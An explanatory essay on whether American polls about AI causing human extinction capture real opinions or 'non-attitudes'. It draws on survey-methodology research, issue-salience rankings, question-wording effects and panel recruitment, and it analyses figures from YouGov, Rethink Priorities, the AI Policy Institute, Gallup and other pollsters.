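# Do polls on AI extinction risk measure real opinion? The "non-attitudes" critique

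## The polls and the idea of a non-attitude

Since 2023, pollsters have repeatedly asked Americans whether artificial intelligence (AI) could threaten humanity, and large shares of respondents, often majorities, have said it could. Advocates of stricter AI rules treat these results as evidence of public demand. Critics call the concern shallow because few people name AI when Gallup asks for the country's most important problem, and because the percentages depend on how the question is worded. Their criticism draws on the political science concept of a non-attitude, which is an answer someone gives a pollster without having had a settled opinion beforehand. The dispute is about how to interpret the polls, not whether AI will cause extinction.

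### What the pollsters asked

On April 3, 2023, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 US adults how concerned they were, if at all, "about the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race." Nineteen percent were very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned, a total of 46%. Earlier questions in the poll had raised the prospect of AI overtaking human intelligence and mentioned fears, expressed in an open letter, of "profound risks to society and humanity." To check whether these questions had affected the answers, YouGov ran a second poll on April 7–11. This poll moved the question about a pause in AI development to a later place and asked about concern only those who did not call extinction by AI impossible. Among 1,000 adult citizens from YouGov's opt-in panel (people who sign up to take online surveys), 18% were very concerned and 28% somewhat concerned, again a total of 46%.

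In the second poll, AI came fifth of nine possible causes of extinction, behind nuclear weapons and world war (66% each), a pandemic (53%) and climate change (52%). A quarter of respondents were at least somewhat concerned about an alien invasion. Before YouGov named any cause, 43% were concerned about human extinction in general. Slightly more were concerned about extinction by AI, even though human extinction in general includes extinction by AI. YouGov took this as a sign that mentioning a cause raises the concern people report.

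The AI Policy Institute (AIPI), a think tank that campaigns for AI regulation, commissioned its first poll from YouGov, which surveyed 1,001 voters online on July 18–21, 2023. AIPI's *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI as New Institute Launches* reports that 86% believed AI could accidentally cause a catastrophic event, though its opening line gives the figure as 83%. It also reports that 76% thought AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race, and that 70% agreed with a version of the CAIS statement, the one-sentence declaration that the Center for AI Safety had published in May with the signatures of many AI researchers and executives. The release paraphrases the questions.

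Rethink Priorities, a research organization, had polled 2,407 US adults about the CAIS statement itself on June 2–3. Respondents, recruited through the online platform Prolific, read that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority," alongside pandemics and nuclear war. After adjusting the results to match the population, the researchers estimated that 59% of adults agreed, 26% disagreed and 12% were neutral, and that 68% worried "only a little bit" or not at all about the negative effects of AI in their daily lives. Asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, respondents gave a median of 15% and a mean of 26%, but the most common answer was about 1%. Jamie Elsey and David Moss, who wrote the report, cautioned that such answers could change considerably depending on the question and the response options, and that agreement with the statement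 might not carry over to specific policies.

General unease about AI was widespread in the autumn of 2026. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reported a survey of 2,140 adults by the AP-NORC Center, which recruits its panel by random sampling. Sixty-four percent thought AI was developing too quickly, 8% too slowly, and eight in ten wanted the government to make human control of AI a priority. In an Ipsos poll of registered voters for Reuters, conducted over six days ending on October 5, 62% worried that AI could get out of control and endanger humanity's future, according to a Taiwanese report, 商傳媒's *美國選民憂 AI 威脅，近六成批川普與國會未嚴肅看待* (2026). The closest match to the 2023 questions is in Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), where 73% were concerned about a potential threat to human survival. The difference between that figure and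 YouGov's 46% should not be read as a trend, because a "potential threat" to survival is a milder thing to be concerned about than the end of the human race.

### Where the idea comes from

In 1956, 1958 and 1960, the Survey Research Center asked the same Americans the same policy questions, on topics including foreign aid, school desegregation and job guarantees. The political scientist Philip Converse expected people with real opinions to repeat them. But in *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), he reported that on a typical question only about thirteen people in twenty took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the ten in twenty expected if everyone had tossed a coin. He guessed that eighteen in twenty members of Congress would have held their positions, but he based that estimate on voting records rather than repeated interviews.

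Converse found that answers from 1956 predicted answers in 1960 about as well as answers from 1958 did. If people had been gradually changing their minds, the link should have been weaker over four years than over two, so this largely ruled out gradual change as the reason for the low stability. Converse showed that only two simple mixtures of people could produce the pattern. In one, some respondents deliberately switch sides at every interview, which is absurd. In the other, a "hard core" holds perfectly stable views and everyone else answers at random each time.

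Converse called the second mixture the "black and white" model. He tried it first on the question he thought most likely to fit, which was whether government or private business should provide things like housing and electric power. The model fit almost perfectly, and it put fewer than 20% of the electorate in the group with real opinions on that issue. It fit the other questions less well, and Converse supposed that a small additional group was genuinely changing its mind on them. Answers also became less stable as the subject became more remote from ordinary life, from jobs at one end to the handling of foreign policy at the other. Critics of the AI polls could cite this pattern, since few subjects are as remote from ordinary life as human extinction.

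Single interviews also provide evidence of hidden non-attitudes, which Smith (1981) reviewed for the National Academy of Sciences in *Nonattitudes*. When interviewers explicitly offer "don't know" as an answer, the share choosing it typically rises by 20 to 25 percentage points. In one study of adults in Champaign-Urbana, between 14% and 47% of those who could not define a term in a question still gave an opinion on it. Pollsters have also asked about laws that do not exist. In the best-known case, George Bishop and colleagues at the University of Cincinnati asked local residents about repealing an invented "Public Affairs Act" of 1975, and roughly a third took a position. Even those answers need not be random, since someone who distrusts Washington has some reason to want any such act repealed.

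### Vague questions and mixed minds

Christopher Achen reanalyzed Converse's data in *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response* (1975) and attributed the inconsistency in people's answers to the questions. A person who always mildly favors foreign aid may agree with a statement supporting it in 1956 and disagree in 1958 if the question and the line between "agree" and "disagree" are vague. Achen estimated the size of this measurement error, and after he corrected for it, nearly all of the inconsistency disappeared. John Pierce and Douglas Rose had already used the same interviews in *Nonattitudes and American Public Opinion* (1974) to reject the thesis that only 20 to 30% of Americans hold true attitudes.

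YouGov's extinction question is open to the same complaint. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *Don’t worry, there’s still time to polarize it* pointed out that "how concerned" is ambiguous. Respondents can take it to mean how worried they are, given how likely they think extinction is, or how much extinction would matter if it happened. Someone who thinks extinction by AI would be terrible but very unlikely could answer either way in good faith, and could answer differently next month.

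Converse answered the charge of bad questions by picking out people who had brought up a subject unprompted elsewhere in the interview. Their answers to the standard question on it were far more stable, nearly as stable as party loyalty. The question worked for people who cared about the subject and failed for everyone else, so it was not simply a bad question. This division seems too neat for Smith, who thought that Converse and his opponents both drew sharp lines where there are only gradations, from no feeling at all, through a spontaneous but sincere reaction, to a firm position.

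John Zaller and Stanley Feldman (1992) built a theory on the middle of that range. They argue that most people hold several conflicting considerations about an issue and answer a survey question from whichever ones happen to be on their minds. For AI, these might include a film about killer robots, a useful chatbot, a news story about a scientist's warning and a general suspicion of technology companies. The same person could say "somewhat concerned" on Monday and "not very concerned" on Friday. Neither answer is a settled opinion, but the answers aren't random, because over many interviews they would center on the balance of what the person has absorbed. On this view, a poll can measure something real about the public even when most individual answers are unstable, and the result should move when the news changes the mix of considerations.

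### What a percentage can and cannot reveal

Converse's model can be put into a formula and applied to a topline, the overall percentage giving each answer. Let *s* be the share of people with settled views, *p* the share of those people who are concerned, and *g* the probability that anyone else answers "concerned." The topline is then

*T* = *sp* + (1 − *s*)*g*

Suppose *s* = 0.3, *p* = 0.8 and *g* = 0.5. Of every 100 respondents, 30 have settled views, and 24 of those are concerned. The other 70 have no view and answer at random with even odds, so 35 of them say they are concerned. The topline is 59%, a majority, although only 24% have a settled view that they are concerned. By coincidence, Rethink Priorities obtained the same figure of 59% for the CAIS statement.

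The formula also limits the critics' argument. If everyone without a view flips a fair coin, the topline is highest when everyone with a settled view is concerned (*p* = 1), and it then equals (1 + *s*)/2. This means *s* must be at least 2*T* − 1, so a topline of 76% requires at least 52% of respondents to hold settled views. Anyone who believes the true share is lower must assume that people without views lean toward "yes." That is quite possible. Some people tend to agree with a statement whatever it says, which survey researchers call acquiescence, and this would raise *g* above one half.

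| Result | Smallest possible *s* with fair coin-flips | *g* needed if *s* = 0.3 and *p* = 0.8 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rethink Priorities: 59% agree with the CAIS statement | 18% | 0.50 |
| AIPI: 70% agree with a version of it | 40% | 0.66 |
| AIPI: 76% see an eventual threat to human existence | 52% | 0.74 |
| AIPI: 86% think AI could cause a catastrophe by accident | 72% | 0.89 |

YouGov's 46% implies only a very small minimum share of real opinions, because random answers alone would produce nearly that figure. The breakdown by age is more informative. In the second April poll, YouGov found that 60% of adults under 30 were concerned about extinction by AI, compared with 30% of those aged 65 and over. Random answers would be about the same in both groups, so the responses contain some signal. That signal may reflect a general outlook rather than a view about AI, since the young were also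 more concerned about asteroids and alien invasions.

None of this yields an estimate of *s*, because a single poll gives one number and the formula has three unknowns. A topline of 59% is equally consistent with a public in which everyone has a settled view and 59% are concerned, and with one in which nobody has a view and everybody guesses "concerned" 59% of the time. Repeating the poll with new respondents does not help, since the same mixture will produce the same topline. When YouGov (2023) asked its question of 1,989 adults that November, 43% were concerned, close to the spring figure. The percentage could stay that steady however many individuals switched answers. In the 1950s, Converse saw national percentages barely move while a third of respondents changed sides.

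To estimate *s*, a pollster has to run a re-interview study, which asks the same people the same question again. People with settled views repeat their answers, and fair coin-flippers repeat theirs half the time, so the share giving the same answer twice is *s* + (1 − *s*)/2. Converse's thirteen in twenty is 0.65, which gives *s* = 0.3, the value in the example above. If the coin may be biased, a third interview is necessary. Among people who waver over three interviews, the number who say "concerned" twice, divided by the number who say it once, equals *g*/(1 − *g*). This ratio gives *g*, the total number of waverers then gives *s*, and the topline gives *p*. A third interview is also useful because, as Zaller and Feldman noted, two cannot separate real changes of mind from random fluctuation.

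Recent work suggests that this method finds too many non-attitudes. In *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability* (2026), Libby Jenke and Gary King gave the same people identical two-way choices twice within one questionnaire, with other questions in between. Across 53 surveys, an average of 23% changed their answer. Improving the wording made little difference, and Jenke and King doubt that missing preferences explain most of the switching. They attribute a large part of it to randomness in human choice, which affects even people who have preferences. Under Converse's formula, a 23% rate of change would mean that 46% of respondents had no view. But if people with settled views also switch 23% of the time, Converse's own figure of seven switchers in twenty implies that *s*, the share of the public with real opinions, is 0.56 rather than 0.3. This is a rough calculation, because most of the recent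 questions were choices between two invented profiles and the 23% includes whatever non-attitudes were present.

### Three claims in one criticism

The word "non-attitude" often covers three different claims about the AI polls, and the evidence for one may be no evidence for another.

Converse's model describes people who have no opinion on an issue. It predicts that they will give inconsistent answers when asked the same question again. Neither an issue ranking nor a low level of everyday worry can establish that people have no opinion.

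A more modest claim is that people have an opinion but hold it weakly. Attitude strength means how stable an opinion is, how well it resists counter-arguments and how far it guides behavior. Someone might tell every pollster for three years that AI is a danger to humanity, then drop the view after one good objection, or never let it affect a vote. Headline poll percentages show almost nothing about attitude strength. Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025), in *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, found that the vast majority of AI survey questions in their database measure what people believe rather than what they feel or do.

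Finally, people may hold an opinion, even a firm one, on an issue with low salience, meaning that it is less on their minds than other issues. The two camps disagree less about this than one might expect. In its 2023 release, AIPI itself called AI "less salient as a political issue than other topics." According to 商傳媒, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Reuters in October 2026 that AI was an important consideration but was not, and should not be, most Americans' top concern. Rethink Priorities' pair of results fits this reading, since a person can agree that governments should guard against extinction from AI, as they might agree about asteroids, and still give the matter very little thought day to day.

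## The critics' case from issue rankings

Critics argue from the gap between how many people say AI could be catastrophic and how few treat it as a priority. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters that The Argument, an online magazine, ran from May 29 to June 3. Twenty-seven percent thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI, but only 6% listed AI as one of their top two issues. A quarter of all the voters polled thought extinction likely and did not list AI.

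Lakshya Jain, who directs the magazine's political data, and Kobe Yank-Jacobs explained the gap by arguing that voters can picture terrible outcomes, but that the danger stays theoretical until it reaches their own lives. The magazine's example was that voters oppose a ban on automation in most industries but not in software engineering and manufacturing, the two most exposed to AI so far. Yank-Jacobs worried that only a crisis would make the issue salient. Jerusalem Demsas, the editor-in-chief, came closer to Converse's argument when she said that "the formation of public opinion on AI is literally happening in real time." She doubted that support for a universal basic income was very informative, because one respondent might be imagining payments of $15,000 and another $50,000.

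In the magazine's account of the conversation, the critics use words such as "theoretical" and "in the abstract" rather than Converse's term "non-attitude." They mostly argue that the issue has low salience, not that voters lack opinions about it. The headline's "don't care" overstates the poll's findings, since voters can care about an issue they rank third or tenth.

### What The Argument's figures imply

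The three published percentages determine the rest of the table. If 27% think extinction likely and 25% think so without ranking AI highly, about 2% think extinction likely and also rank AI highly. That leaves about 4% who rank AI highly without calling extinction likely.

| Share of all voters | AI in top two issues | AI not in top two | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Call extinction from AI likely | 2% | 25% | 27% |
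| Do not call it likely | 4% | 69% | 73% |
| Total | 6% | 94% | 100% |

Voters who think AI will probably wipe out humanity are barely more likely than others to treat AI as a priority. About 7% of them (2 of 27) rank AI among their top two issues, compared with 5 to 6% of everyone else (4 of 73).

This calculation uses rounded figures, and rounding has a large effect on a figure as small as 2%. If each published percentage could be off by up to half a point, the rate among believers could be anywhere from 4% to 11%, and the rate among everyone else from 3% to 7%. Believers could therefore be anywhere from half as likely as others to prioritize AI to three times as likely. The magazine describes the 25% as "exactly one-quarter," and if that is literally true, the ranges narrow to 6–9% and 4–7%. There is also sampling error. The 2% amounts to about 60 people, and the margin of error on the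 difference between the two groups is about two points even before allowing for weighting, so the true difference could easily be zero.

The headline figure, the 25% of voters who expected extinction but didn't rank AI highly, is less surprising than it looks. Only 6% ranked AI highly, so at least 21% had to fall into this group, however sincere they were. It is more telling that the result is so close to the figure unrelated answers would produce, which is a little over 25%.

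That result fits the critics' case, but it has other explanations. A voter might expect extinction in the distant future, doubt that any politician can prevent it, or use both choices for problems on which the candidates disagree. In the same table, about two-thirds of the voters who put AI in their top two issues did not call extinction likely (between 45% and 85%, allowing for rounding). AI's current political weight therefore seems to come largely from other worries.

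### How often people name AI

Gallup asks a random sample of adults by telephone, "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" Respondents answer in their own words, and Gallup sorts the answers into categories. The category closest to AI is "advancement of computers/technology." In Gallup's *Most Important Problem* series, less than 0.5% of respondents gave an answer in this category from May to July 2026, and 1% did in August, September and October. In October, 17% named the cost of living. Gallup (2026) interviewed 1,200 adults for the July poll, so less than 0.5% of that sample is fewer than six people.

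Gallup's technology category is a rough measure of concern about AI. It can include complaints about other technology, and someone afraid of losing a job to AI might be counted under unemployment. The question also asks about "this country today," so a future danger to the whole species would be an odd answer. Still, direct questions find much more concern. In September, when 1% of Gallup's respondents named technology, 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026).

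Slightly more people choose AI when it appears on a list. In Echelon Insights' *June 2026 Voter Omnibus Topline* (2026), voters chose the biggest and second-biggest issues facing the country from one list. Four percent chose AI first or second, and 46% chose the cost of living. In Puck's *July 2026 Voter Omnibus Topline* (2026), the figures were 4% and 45%.

AI was also missing from the ten most common specific answers to a broader open question. For *2026* (2025), AP-NORC asked respondents in December 2025 to name up to five problems facing "the United States and the world" that they wanted the government to work on. Respondents could therefore include global dangers and secondary concerns. The top ten specific answers ranged from immigration, at 44%, to taxes, at 13%.

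| Question | AI | Abortion | Environment | Cost of living |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gallup, October 2026: most important problem, in own words | 1% (computers and technology) | 1% | 1% | 17% |
| Puck, July 2026: two biggest issues, from a list | 4% | 2% | 6% | 45% |
| AP-NORC, December 2025: up to five problems, in own words | Not in top ten | 4% | 12% | 18% |

In Punchbowl News' April survey of senior congressional staff, *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), 6% expected AI or data centers to be among the three issues that mattered most to midterm voters, compared with 93% for inflation and the cost of living. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), a paper on how to mobilize the public over AI risk, argues that when an issue has low salience, elites and institutions shape policy more than any popular mandate does. The paper accepts both that AI ranks low and that the public broadly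 favors strong regulation, so on its account the public has a view that politicians can safely ignore.

### Abortion also drew 1%

The reply to the critics is that people also rarely name issues on which they hold real opinions. In the same Gallup table, abortion and the environment each drew 1% in October 2026, and few people would call American opinion on abortion a non-attitude. In July, 28 of 48 specific categories drew 1% or less, including taxes, unemployment, terrorism and guns. Nobody in the sample named Social Security, though plenty of Americans have firm views on it.

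By design, the question gives people room for one or two answers (the July responses added up to 133%), and most of those answers are about the government, immigration and the economy. An opinion can be strong, widespread and decades old and still almost never come first. One would expect a score of 1% whether people had no view about AI or had one but were thinking about grocery prices, so the score gives little reason to prefer either explanation.

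Changes over time support the same reading. AP-NORC found that mentions of abortion or women's rights fell from 16% in December 2024 to 4% a year later, while mentions of the environment fell from 21% to 12%. Other subjects probably pushed abortion out of mind, since an eighth of the public is unlikely to have lost its opinion on it in twelve months. An issue's rank depends on which other issues compete with it. In 2026, the economy, healthcare and the conflict with Iran led voters' priorities, as Saad (2026) reported in *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*.

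When a poll asks about issues one at a time, respondents don't have to choose between them. Kiley, Shepard and colleagues found in *With Americans in a Sour Mood, Democratic Voters Are More Engaged* (2026) that 62% of registered voters considered education important to their vote. In Puck's July poll, 2% picked education as one of the two biggest issues. Both results can be accurate, because the first question let people call any number of issues important, while the second limited them to two.

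The abortion comparison shows that people can rank an issue low and still have real opinions about it, but it doesn't show that opinions about AI resemble opinions about abortion. The evidence that abortion opinions are real comes from outside the rankings, from decades of argument, organized movements and votes. Concern about extinction from AI has had only a few years to produce similar evidence.

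### AI among other causes of extinction

Rankings of national issues mix concern about extinction with concern about jobs, electricity bills and everything else people associate with AI. Comparing AI with other possible causes of human extinction is a fairer test. In August 2025, for YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), 1,128 adult citizens chose up to three causes of human extinction that they thought most likely. Sixteen percent chose robots or AI, which put it fifth, behind nuclear war (55%), climate change (34%), a pandemic (26%) and an asteroid or meteor (22%), and just ahead of a volcano or tsunami (15%). In Britain, Rethink Priorities likewise concluded that AI risk worried the public substantially less than nuclear weapons or climate change, though it was not a wholly niche concern.

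Limiting people to three choices filters out respondents who are somewhat concerned about everything. An alien invasion, which worried a quarter of respondents when YouGov asked about each cause separately in 2023, drew only 2%. AI drew 16%, against 46% in 2023, while the gap for nuclear war was much smaller, at 55% against 66%. These differences are not trends, because one question was about concern and the other about likelihood, and some drop is automatic when people can pick only three causes. Still, the pattern suggests that a fair amount of the 46% was general willingness to worry, and that worry about AI is more substantial than worry about aliens.

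The age breakdown supports the same conclusion. When people had to choose, 21% of adults under 30 and 11% of those 65 and over picked AI. For asteroids, the figures were 13% and 24%. A gloomier outlook among young people might have explained the age gap in 2023, but it cannot explain this pattern. The groups are small, at 293 and 216 people, so the ten-point gap on AI is only a little larger than sampling error could produce.

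The extinction question can also be used to test The Argument's reasoning. If people who expect a catastrophe but don't rank it as a top issue are not serious about it, the same must be true of climate change and nuclear war. Climate change was among the most likely causes of extinction for 34% of respondents, but only 6% in Puck's poll chose the environment, including climate change, as one of the two biggest issues. The gap is even larger for nuclear war. More than half of YouGov's respondents picked it, but in Gallup's July 2026 poll only 2% named war in general as the most important problem, and another 3% named war in the Middle East. The comparison is loose, because it combines different surveys and because the "most likely" cause of extinction may still be very unlikely. But it implies that either nearly all public belief about catastrophe is shallow, not just belief about AI, or a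 ranking of national issues is a poor test of such beliefs.

Another question in the same survey gives critics better evidence that opinions about AI are thin. Forty percent of respondents said they understood the issues surrounding AI "not very much" or "not at all." People can hold sincere views on subjects they understand poorly, but one would expect a new argument or question to change those views more easily.

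### The quarrel over Blue Rose Research

AI's position also depends on who compiles the ranking. Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026), a slide deck from Democratic strategist David Shor's polling firm, ranked AI 29th of 39 issues but reported that its importance had grown more over the past year than that of any other issue. Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollster Finds* made a bolder claim from the same research, that AI had overtaken guns, climate change and abortion.

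Other data support part of that claim. In Puck's July poll, AI, at 4%, ranked above abortion and gun rights, at 2% each, but below the environment and climate change, at 6%. The differences are small, and few people named abortion that year, so AI needed few mentions to pass it. AI's rank of 29th out of 39 puts it in the bottom third. Defenders who cite the rise and critics who cite the rank would both be reporting the poll accurately.

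In *Polling as Propaganda*, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology policy think tank, rejected the whole exercise. It called the deck a Democratic Party messaging document, noting that the closing material measures how much videos about AI increase support for Democrats. ITIF also objected to forced choices. In one question, respondents had to choose between helping workers who lose their jobs, even if that limits tech profits, and giving tech companies incentives, even if they profit while eliminating American jobs. Fifty-eight percent chose helping workers, an answer ITIF thought the wording had made almost inevitable.

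The complaint about forced choices is fair, but it concerns the policy questions. AI's rank among 39 issues does not depend on how Blue Rose described tech profits, and a firm trying to make AI look urgent would be unlikely to publicize a rank of 29th. ITIF itself accepted that the underlying public anxieties were real.

Very little of this dispute is about extinction. Blue Rose asked about layoffs, wages, prices and who should pay for protecting workers. Other evidence that AI has begun to matter in elections also concerns practical issues. Kiley and colleagues found that 61% of voters dislike elected officials who support building data centers in their area, while 8% like them. If concern about jobs and data centers raised AI's ranking, that would not show that more people had settled views about human survival.

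One Blue Rose question comes closer to the subject. Asked what would happen if AI became more intelligent than humans, 69% expected it to be mostly harmful to people and 17% mostly beneficial. ITIF dismissed this as a "science-fiction hypothetical," which is close to calling the 69% a non-attitude. It preferred another result as a reflection of "actual public sentiment," in which 44% were optimistic about the future development of AI and 41% were pessimistic. But ITIF left out a third result on the same slide, in which only 18% were optimistic about AI's long-term impact on society and 39% were pessimistic. If 44% is the public's actual level of optimism, it is hard to see why optimism would be less than half that on such a similar question.

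Naming AI as a cause seems to have raised concern in Blue Rose's job questions, as YouGov suspected it had for extinction in 2023. Fifty-two percent were concerned that they or a family member would lose a job in the next year, but 56% were concerned about losing one in that time because of AI.

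## Whether answers hold up when the question changes

Polls on AI and extinction produce very different percentages. In many cases the questions were about different things, though critics often blame the wording. In April 2023, YouGov found that 44% of Americans thought AI was very or somewhat likely to cause human extinction, with no deadline. Rethink Priorities (2023) added deadlines in a poll of 2,444 US adults that month. Nine percent thought extinction by AI was at least moderately likely within 10 years, and 22% within 50 years. When asked for the single most likely cause of human extinction, 4% picked AI.

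One person could give all of these answers without contradiction if they thought that AI may end humanity some day, but probably not soon, and that nuclear war is a likelier cause. The Argument's 27% in 2026 came from another question. These gaps are between different questions, so none of them is a wording effect, which is a change in answers caused by phrasing the same question differently. The cleanest way to detect a wording effect is to randomly assign respondents to different versions of a question, so that only the wording differs between groups.

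The deadlines also provide a little evidence that people weren't answering at random, since random guessers would not have said yes more than twice as often for 50 years as for 10. But seeing both deadlines may have prompted some respondents to give a higher answer for the longer one.

### Rewording the same question

The closest thing to a test of wording comes from polls about pausing AI research, which an open letter had called for in March 2023. YouGov asked about a pause in three ways and found 58–61% in support and 19–23% opposed. One version mentioned that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed the letter. Rethink Priorities said only that "some" had signed, and added that other technology leaders disagreed. It found 51% in support and 25% opposed, a lead of 26 points compared with about 40 in YouGov's results.

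Wording may not explain the whole drop, because the two pollsters also used different samples. In one of YouGov's own versions, a short statement of the opposing view made almost no difference (60% in favor, 21% opposed). Polls can also differ widely when their wording is very similar. In January, Monmouth University asked whether a federal agency should regulate AI as the Food and Drug Administration regulates drugs, and found 55% in favor and 41% opposed. In April, Rethink Priorities asked a very similar question and found 70% in favor and 21% opposed. That 15-point gap in support is larger than the gap on the pause.

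The share of respondents who expected AI to do more good than harm also varied widely, from 9% in Monmouth's poll to 48% in Rethink Priorities' poll. Monmouth had described AI as "computers that can think for themselves," while Rethink Priorities let respondents choose between more degrees of good and harm. Rethink Priorities was not sure what caused the difference, and neither figure is a safe basis for claims about public optimism. Rethink Priorities also warned that the topic was new to most respondents and that more work was needed to make sure the questions were not collecting "pseudo-opinions," which are much the same as non-attitudes.

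Support for banning factory farming is an example of a fragile poll result. One group's poll found almost half of US adults in favor of a ban, but when Rethink Priorities replicated the work, support was close to 15%. One of its researchers suggested two reasons to expect a larger gap between stated and actual support on factory farming than on AI. Most respondents eat animal products, so a ban conflicts with their own habits. Most also believe that factory farming is widely seen as bad, which makes it awkward to defend in a survey.

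Social pressure seems weaker for AI. Rethink Priorities asked respondents what share of other Americans thought extinction by AI was at least moderately likely within 10 years. The average guess was 18%, twice the share who said so themselves. If people had been exaggerating their fears to fit in, we would expect the opposite pattern, although they may have misjudged everyone else.

Self-interest is a stronger objection now than it was in 2023. About a third of adults had used AI many times or almost every day in the previous month, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026). Yet in Annenberg's full results, 63% of these heavy users said the government had done too little to regulate AI, not far below the 71% of non-users. Heavy users might answer differently if asked about a rule that took away a tool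 they use.

### How the advocacy polls put their questions

The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a survey of 1,007 likely voters on June 10–11, found that 86% agreed that "There should be a guaranteed 'off switch' for the most powerful AI systems." It also found that 84% agreed that Congress should address the risk of losing control of AI, and 82% that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show they can control it.

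All three items asked people to agree or disagree with a statement, and the survey included no reversed versions, so it can't be used to measure how much of the agreement was acquiescence. Acquiescence is unlikely to account for the whole majority, though. For 86% to agree on the off switch, 72% of the sample would have to agree automatically if the rest were evenly split.

Other surveys also show some sign of acquiescence. *Support for AI Development* (Jones, 2026) asks people whether they agree with the statement "I support further development of artificial intelligence," and the average answer in May 2026 was still on the agreeing side. Americans thus tend to agree with statements in favor of AI development and also with statements in favor of restricting it. The two views are compatible, but acquiescence would produce the same pattern. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025)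 uses a better design. It asked respondents to rate both "I support" and "I oppose" government regulation that slows AI development, then reversed the second score before averaging the two, which partly cancels out automatic agreement.

The item about Congress also combines two claims, that "there is a serious risk of losing control of these systems" and that Congress should address that risk, so someone who doubts the first has no clear way to answer. In the published order, the item follows six questions about government oversight of AI, two of which list cyberattacks, bioweapons and nuclear attacks.

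Much of the survey is more balanced. The AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026), which gives the full wording, includes eight questions that present arguments from both supporters and critics of a policy. Support on these ranged from 55% to 71% and averaged 65%, compared with 84% for the three one-sided statements. Every policy question offered a "not sure" option, which 15% to 20% chose on the balanced questions and 9–10% chose on the statements. Because the policies differ, these gaps don't isolate the effect of wording, but the lack of a counterargument could well have increased agreement with the statements.

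Some of the survey's most useful results concern banning AI systems more powerful than today's until research shows they are safe.

| Question in the June 2026 survey | Support |
| --- | --- |
| Companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show control (agree or disagree) | 82% |
| Temporary ban on more powerful AI, against no regulation | 63% |
| Temporary ban on more powerful AI, against mandatory safety standards | 21% |

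At least 61% of respondents agreed that companies should hold off on smarter-than-human AI but didn't choose the ban when the alternative was safety standards. These respondents need not be confused, since someone can find a proposal acceptable and still prefer another. The choices also fit a sensible ranking, with standards ahead of a ban and a ban ahead of no regulation, which random answers would not produce. AIPI itself reads the 63% more as a rejection of no regulation than as a call for a ban. Quoting the 82% as support for a ban would be a misuse of the figure.

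AIPI also says that support for federal oversight holds up across eight framings, ranging from 59% to 78%, and that it used split-sample experiments. But the eight questions describe different policies, and the published results list a smaller sample only for questions about past votes and party leaning. If all 1,007 voters answered all eight policy questions, the results cannot isolate the effect of wording, and some respondents may have tried to stay consistent with their earlier answers.

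*Trump and AI* (2026), a poll from September 15–16, asked 1,007 likely voters a much simpler question, "Which do you prioritize most when it comes to AI?" Seventy-six percent chose safety, 12% chose innovation and 11% were not sure. The results sheet names no sponsor. Its layout closely resembles those of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Principles* (2026) and Demand Progress' *National AI Toplines* (2025), so readers can't tell from the format who paid for the poll. The question has no slanted introduction, but "safety" could mean anything from protecting children online to preventing extinction.

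A Fox News poll in December 2025 made the choice harder by giving voters a reason to favor speed, which was to stay ahead of countries like China. Eight in ten still preferred a careful approach to developing AI, and two in ten preferred rapid advancement.

### Who joins an opt-in panel

AIPI recruited its respondents from opt-in panels through a supplier called Cint. Weighting can give such a sample the right proportion of young people or Republicans, but it can't ensure that the young people who join panels resemble those who don't. AIPI defends its results by saying that YouGov repeated some of its questions in 2023 and got similar answers, but YouGov's panel is also opt-in, so the two could share the same bias.

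Comparing AIPI's results with those of Pew Research Center (2026), which recruits its panel by random sampling, is a better check. In June 2026, 52% of Pew's respondents were more concerned than excited about the increased use of AI in daily life. AIPI's figure that month was 56%, from a similar question with different answer options. Fox News, which samples from voter files, also found strong demand for regulation, with 77% of registered voters saying it was extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address the issue (Balara, 2026, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*). Opt-in panels therefore do not seem to have created the public's general unease.

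The age breakdowns are less reassuring because they conflict. AIPI found that concern rose from 41% among voters under 35 to 73% among those 65 and older. That same summer, Annenberg's randomly recruited panel showed the reverse, with 47% of adults under 30 and 30% of those 65 and older expecting AI's impact on the country to be negative. YouGov's 2023 extinction poll had also found more concern among the young. The conflict may come from differences in the questions rather than in how respondents were recruited, but a poll with a plausible overall figure can still be wrong about particular age groups.

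### What people picture when they hear "AI"

A 2025 Ipsos poll found Americans almost evenly split on whether AI products and services have more benefits than drawbacks (42% to 41%), while a Pew poll that year found that 50% were more concerned than excited about AI and only 10% were more excited than concerned. Someone who finds a chatbot useful but worries about unemployment could contribute to both of these seemingly contradictory results.

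For *What Do People Really Think About AI?*, the online publication Second Raven asked 500 US adults in October 2025 the Ipsos question about whether AI has more benefits than drawbacks. An AI interviewer then asked what they had been thinking about. Most had pictured tools such as ChatGPT, while others had thought of virtual assistants, fitness trackers or something futuristic. Among those who considered only the effects on individuals, 62% agreed that AI had more benefits and 10% disagreed. Among the 36% who also considered society, 31% agreed and 39% disagreed.

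These figures imply that a poll's overall result can change without anyone changing their mind about either kind of effect. If the share of respondents who considered society rose from 36% to 60%, and each group kept answering as before, agreement would fall from about 51% to 43%. Zaller and Feldman described this process. But respondents were interviewed after they answered, so some may have mentioned society to justify a dislike of AI they already had.

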